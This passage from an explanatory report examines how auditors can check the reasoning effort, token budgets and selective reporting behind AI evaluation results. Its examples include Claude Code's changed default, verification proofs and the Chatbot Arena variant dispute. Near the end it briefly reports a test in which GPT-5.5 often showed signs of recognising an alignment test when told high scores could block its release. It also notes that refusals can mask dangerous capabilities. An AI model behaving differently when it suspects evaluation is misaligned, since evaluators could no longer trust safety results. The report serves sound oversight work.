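These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zero false alarms in 16 tests is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. Fang and colleagues later ran 28 more tests on a larger group of models without a false alarm. If the true rate is the same for both groups, the combined results lower that limit to about 7%. *CoIn*'s complete audit should raise fewer false alarms than its separate classifiers, because an honest provider that fails one round gets more chances to pass.

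### The changed default in Claude Code

A developer can change the reasoning effort customers get without changing the model or its API. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent, and described the change in unusual detail in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, the default effort was "high". Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to "medium" for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". Anthropic told users about the change and the reasons for it in a message inside the product.

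Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting more visible, with notices at startup and a selector, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days. According to Anthropic, the defaults after the reversal were "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for every other model.

Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that some users could not choose a higher setting in the meantime, because the Pro versions of Cowork, a related product, and of the Claude desktop app did not let them change the default. It also quoted the head of Claude Code as saying that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers, but according to Anthropic, the default had returned to high effort a week before the article appeared. Fortune may have used an older statement. An auditor would need Anthropic's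 release records to determine which customers had which setting on 10 April.

Two other changes make it hard to measure the effect of the lower default. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and on 16 April it added an instruction to write less. Anthropic later found that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, so that figure does not measure the effect of moving from high to medium effort. Anthropic admits its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

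Claude Code sends the effort level to Anthropic's API with each request, so monitoring the API would not have revealed the new default. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API at high effort in March would have got high effort, while most Claude Code users were on medium. To catch such changes, an auditor needs to install the public version of the product, leave its settings unchanged, and record the effort level it sends or displays. A daily check of that field would detect a new default much sooner than a benchmark could.

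### Logs and configuration records

Request logs are the best evidence ordinarily available of the setting used for a published result. A useful log shows the effort, budgets and reasoning-token count for each run. The auditor should choose which runs to inspect. If 5% of the runs behind a score used a different setting, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954). The auditor should also check for undisclosed attempts by comparing the number of logged runs with the number reported.

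An auditor who has the raw reasoning can count the tokens independently and see whether the output limit cut the model off. If the effort label is part of the prompt, the auditor may be able to read it there. But logs and transcripts are still the developer's own records. Comparing them with billing data, or with logs kept by an outside evaluator, makes selective deletion harder to hide.

The auditor needs broader access, probably on site, to find out whether the developer withheld a stronger setting. The code that checks incoming requests should show which effort levels the server accepts, and access rules should show which are limited to staff. The auditor can also use usage records to identify the internal runs that took longest or used the most compute. Such a search could have found the in-between effort level that OpenAI used for one of its monitors but does not offer to customers.

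Staff may also use a different version of the product than customers do. At Anthropic, an internal experiment and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning made the March bug harder to reproduce. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. An auditor who inspects only a staff member's computer could miss a problem that affects customers.

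### Re-running or proving a response

If an auditor has a trusted copy of the model, re-running a request on it can provide stronger evidence than the provider's logs. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to do this for open-weight models. The auditor sends requests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, and checks whether the trusted copy produces nearly the same output. The match isn't always exact because of small numerical differences between machines. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a third party can use to check which model and prompt were used. For a closed model, the developer would have to let the auditor re-run requests on the developer's premises, with access to the hidden prompt.

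Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a statement identifying that software. A customer could then check the signature without seeing the model. Cai and colleagues consider this approach promising, but it requires providers to adopt suitable hardware. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and that the approach does not extend to some AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

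*FlashProve-Next* uses cryptography instead. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, hidden prompts and other settings, including the reasoning effort, without revealing them. After each response, it produces a proof based on random samples of the computation, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer. A provider that had committed to high effort could not produce a valid proof for a response generated at a lower setting.

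Producing the proof still takes a lot of computation. It took about 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is far smaller than a commercial flagship. The default version also lets a provider skip almost half of the computation and still pass the check. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song also excludes cases in which the model decides to reason less under the committed prompt, so a valid proof would confirm the effort setting but not that the model reasoned for long. The work is a recent preprint by a single author, and other researchers may still find errors in it.

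Even a perfect proof would cover only one response and one configuration. A developer could commit to a model at "high" effort, prove every answer it gives an evaluator, and still run the same weights at "max" for its own staff, under a separate commitment or none. All the proofs would be valid, and the evaluator would have no evidence of the stronger setting. More honest runs at "high" would not reveal it, because the developer can keep the "max" setting entirely separate from them.

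A developer can almost always allow more tokens or more attempts, so auditors can ask for a narrower statement that is easier to check. The developer could state, for example, that no internal run of the model between two dates used more than 50 million tokens per attempt, and that staff had no effort level above "max". A single contrary log would disprove this. To support it, the auditor would need to account for all the computing the developer used to run the model in that period, including runs on outside cloud services.

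## When a missing setting should lower trust

Auditors often have to judge a claim before anyone has checked it. If the developer left out the reasoning setting or token budget, the auditor has to consider which result the developer would have wanted to show.

### Two true statements about one model

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of difficult hacking tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points, so the model solves 40% with 64 million tokens. Its developer has promised stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 20%. The developer writes on its product page, which is meant to attract security companies, that the model solves 40% of expert hacking tasks. It gives a score of 15%, below the threshold, in its safety report. Both statements are true because the first score used 64 million tokens per attempt and the second used 2 million.

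Each document reports the score that the other's readers need. A security company that runs the model with 2 million tokens will solve 15% of such tasks, while a regulator worried about well-funded attackers needs to know that the model can solve 40% with a larger budget. Because neither document mentions the budget, someone who read both might assume that the scores came from different tests or different versions of the model.

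How a reader should interpret a missing compute budget depends on the claim. It is prudent to assume that ordinary use will give a lower score than the one in an advertisement, and that more compute would give a higher score than the one in a safety report.

Developers do not always follow these incentives. Anthropic gave its models 30 attempts at hacking challenges in safety tests, which made them look more dangerous. A high hacking score can also impress customers, so a developer may have mixed motives even in a safety report.

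### Choosing the best of several results

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing among honest results. Suppose it tests five configurations that are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and measures each with an independent error of 2 points (one standard deviation). It then publishes the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the true value:

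expected published score = 50 + 1.163 × 2 = 52.3

The excess grows with the number of configurations and the measurement error. Near a 50% success rate, a benchmark of 100 tasks with one attempt at each has an error of about 5 points, and reducing that to 2 points requires about 625 tasks.

| Configurations tried | Average excess, 2-point error | Average excess, 5-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
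| 2 | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 9.3 points |

An auditor cannot simply subtract these figures from a published score, because the assumptions often fail. Developers usually test every configuration on the same tasks, so an easy set raises all the scores together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess from choosing the best of five falls from 2.3 to 1.6 points. Configurations may also differ in quality. If one is truly 10 points better than the rest, the developer will almost always choose it, and nearly all of its lead will be real.

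The same calculation applies in reverse to a safety claim: a developer that publishes the lowest of five scores will understate the success rate by 2.3 points on average. A model with a true rate of 21% would typically be reported at 18.7%, below a 20% threshold. Publishing the highest score would also be inaccurate, but it would overstate the risk.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a similar effect in auctions for oil tracts, called the winner's curse. The highest bidder has probably overestimated how much oil there is, and can compensate by bidding less or gathering more information. A developer can gather more information by running its chosen configuration again on fresh tasks and publishing the new score. On average, that score will equal the configuration's true success rate, no matter how many other configurations the developer tried first.

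### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selection concerns models rather than reasoning settings. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors submit a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the operator converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested several private variants at once and published a score only for the one they released. In March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

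Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from 10 in a summary. They also tested the leaderboard itself by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

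LMArena, the operator, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it distinguished finding a variant that people really prefer, which it considers part of a benchmark's job, from picking one that had lucky votes.

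That distinction is sound, but the overlapping intervals do not refute the criticism, because any gain from choosing between identical copies comes from random variation. The intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points per copy if they are 95% intervals. Identical copies would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. With the same standard error, the best of 50 identical copies would score about 24 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which would require nearly five times as many votes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many votes each variant has when the developer chooses.

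Both sides had something at stake, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that large companies submit more because they build more.

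The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets a developer test several variants privately and sends the results only to that developer. But Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. Those votes work like a second run on fresh tasks, so they should remove most of the advantage a variant gained by luck. Readers still do not learn how many variants the developer tried, and the policy does not mention reasoning settings.

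New votes do not help if the variant on the leaderboard differs from the product. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena now requires written confirmation that a model listed shortly before its public release is identical to the version that will be released. An auditor could ask for similar confirmation that the effort level and token budget used in testing match those of the product.

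### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have a strong argument for distrusting omissions. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer will conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer will assume the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best by stating the exact number.

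The same reasoning applies to token budgets. Suppose five developers each report that their model stayed below a danger threshold when tested with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 million tokens respectively. If nobody states a budget, readers might assume the average, 13.6 million. The developer that used 50 million can make its claim more convincing by disclosing its budget. The average among the other four is only 4.5 million, so the developer that used 10 million now has a reason to disclose too. The developers that used 5 and 2 million follow in turn. Only the developer that used 1 million stays silent, and readers can guess that its budget was small. Economists call this unravelling.

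In practice, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete, for reasons Dranove and Jin review in *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*. One reason is cost. If disclosure is expensive, only sellers above some quality level will pay for it, so the silent group will include average sellers as well as the worst. A missing token budget is therefore more suspicious than a missing inference-scaling curve, which can take many extra runs to produce.

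A developer may also not know how its model's score changes with the reasoning budget. If it tested only one budget, it has no other results to withhold. A strict disclosure rule could even lead developers to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. Similarly, a developer that had to publish a score for every budget it tried might stop testing at a low one.

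Readers can also fail to notice what is missing. Milgrom's version of the argument works only if buyers can detect that a seller is withholding something, which includes verifying a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". An auditor who does not know how many tests a developer ran cannot tell whether any results were withheld. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst fact reported. This protects the buyer only if they know that there were other facts.

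The wording of a disclosure matters too, because Grossman's result holds only for statements that others can check. He contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". "High effort" has some of the same vagueness, while "64 million tokens and one attempt per task" is much easier to check against logs.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple game in which senders had private information that they could disclose to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers tended to withhold more. Professional auditors may be warier than the game's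 participants, but they rarely get such feedback because they seldom learn which setting a developer omitted. The dispute over OpenAI's o3 was unusual because outsiders could eventually test a public version.

How much an omission should lower trust depends on how often developers with good tests make the same omission. Most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget, so a missing budget currently says little about any one developer. Suppose an auditor initially believes that half of all safety tests use too little compute. If 80% of those weak tests and 60% of the adequate ones come without a stated budget, then

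P(weak test | no budget stated) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%

The omission raises the auditor's estimated probability that the test was inadequate only from 50% to 57%. If a standard reporting form became common and only 10% of adequate tests omitted the budget, the same omission would raise it to 89%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an omission should lower trust more once reporting is normal. A refusal to answer a direct question should also lower trust more than a gap in a system card, unless the developer has a credible reason for secrecy.

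These probabilities are about the quality of the test, and an omission can be innocent. Either way, the safety claim lacks support because nobody can tell how much compute it covers.

### Whether full disclosure would add much trust

Few members of the public can interpret a budget of 32 million tokens, but publishing every setting is still useful because an auditor can interpret them for the public, much as rating agencies assess bonds. However, companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that published ratings can be biased even if every agency is accurate on average, because sellers shop around and disclose selectively. An audit report should therefore include who chose the auditor and who paid.

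The more serious objection is that nobody has verified the settings, since a precise budget can make an unchecked score look more reliable than it is. Dranove and Jin describe research on conflicts of interest in which disclosure had perverse effects, as people did not discount biased advice enough and advisers could feel freer to exaggerate. A specific statement still gives an auditor something to test, and a developer that invents a budget takes a greater legal risk than one that stays silent.

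If a statement is too costly to verify, Grossman's alternative is a warranty based on something the buyer can observe. A developer could promise to add safeguards if any outside evaluator exceeded 20% at a setting available to customers. The developer would not have to reveal anything about its internal tests, but the promise would not cover settings reserved for staff.

Security and commercial secrecy can justify withholding a jailbreak or an unusual elicitation method, but rarely an effort label or token budget. Even a complete record of settings leaves some doubts, such as whether the model was trying. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in a control version.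 A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can also come from refusals that a jailbreak would overcome, and OpenAI recommends reporting how many samples were affected by refusals.

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss and makes governments and customers more confident in the results. They add that lasting access to the same model prevents developers from publishing only their best runs. These arguments are plausible but do not measure how much trust rises. Disclosure probably helps most when an outsider has enough access to act on it.

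### One safety claim in four versions

Model A, the model discussed earlier, solves 15% of the hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and 40% with 64 million. Model B also solves 15% with 2 million tokens, but it levels off at 17% from 8 million onwards. Both developers used 625 tasks with one attempt at each, and both claim that their model stays below the 20% threshold.

| Version of the claim | What it supports for model A | What it supports for model B |
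|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 15%" | It scored 15% in some configuration | The same |
| "The model scored 15% at high effort" | It scored 15% in some configuration at high effort | The same |
| Full budget, attempts, harness and curve up to 64 million tokens | It reaches the threshold at 4 million tokens, so the claim fails | It stays below the threshold in this setup, if the developer's data are honest and complete |
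| The same curve, checked by an outsider | The outsider confirms that the claim fails | It stays below the threshold in this setup, with much less reliance on the developer |

The first two versions would be identical for a model safely below the threshold and one that can reach twice that threshold. The effort label helps an outsider repeat the test, but the result for model A could be 10% with 1 million tokens or 40% with 64 million. Neither version should persuade an auditor that stronger safeguards are unnecessary.

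The curve shows how the two models differ. Model A's developer could honestly claim only that the model stays below 20% with fewer than 4 million tokens. Model B's score of 17% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so the upper end of the range is just under the threshold. With 100 tasks, the margin would be about 7 points, so the same score would not rule out a breach.

Even then, the claim covers only single attempts. If model B had a 17% chance of solving each task and its attempts were independent, it would solve 84% of the tasks within ten attempts. A claim about attackers who can retry therefore needs a second curve showing success against the number of attempts.

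For the fourth version, the outside evaluator should rerun several points on the curve with fresh tasks of the same difficulty and compare the settings with the logs. If the new scores agree within their margins of error, an auditor can accept model B's claim for that harness, budget and date. The developer could still have a stronger setting that the evaluator never saw. The auditor should also ask how many outside evaluators the developer hired. If three evaluators each measured model B with an independent error of 1.5 points and the developer published only the lowest result, it would be about 1.3 points too low on average. The developer can prevent this by agreeing before the tests that every evaluator may publish, whatever the score.
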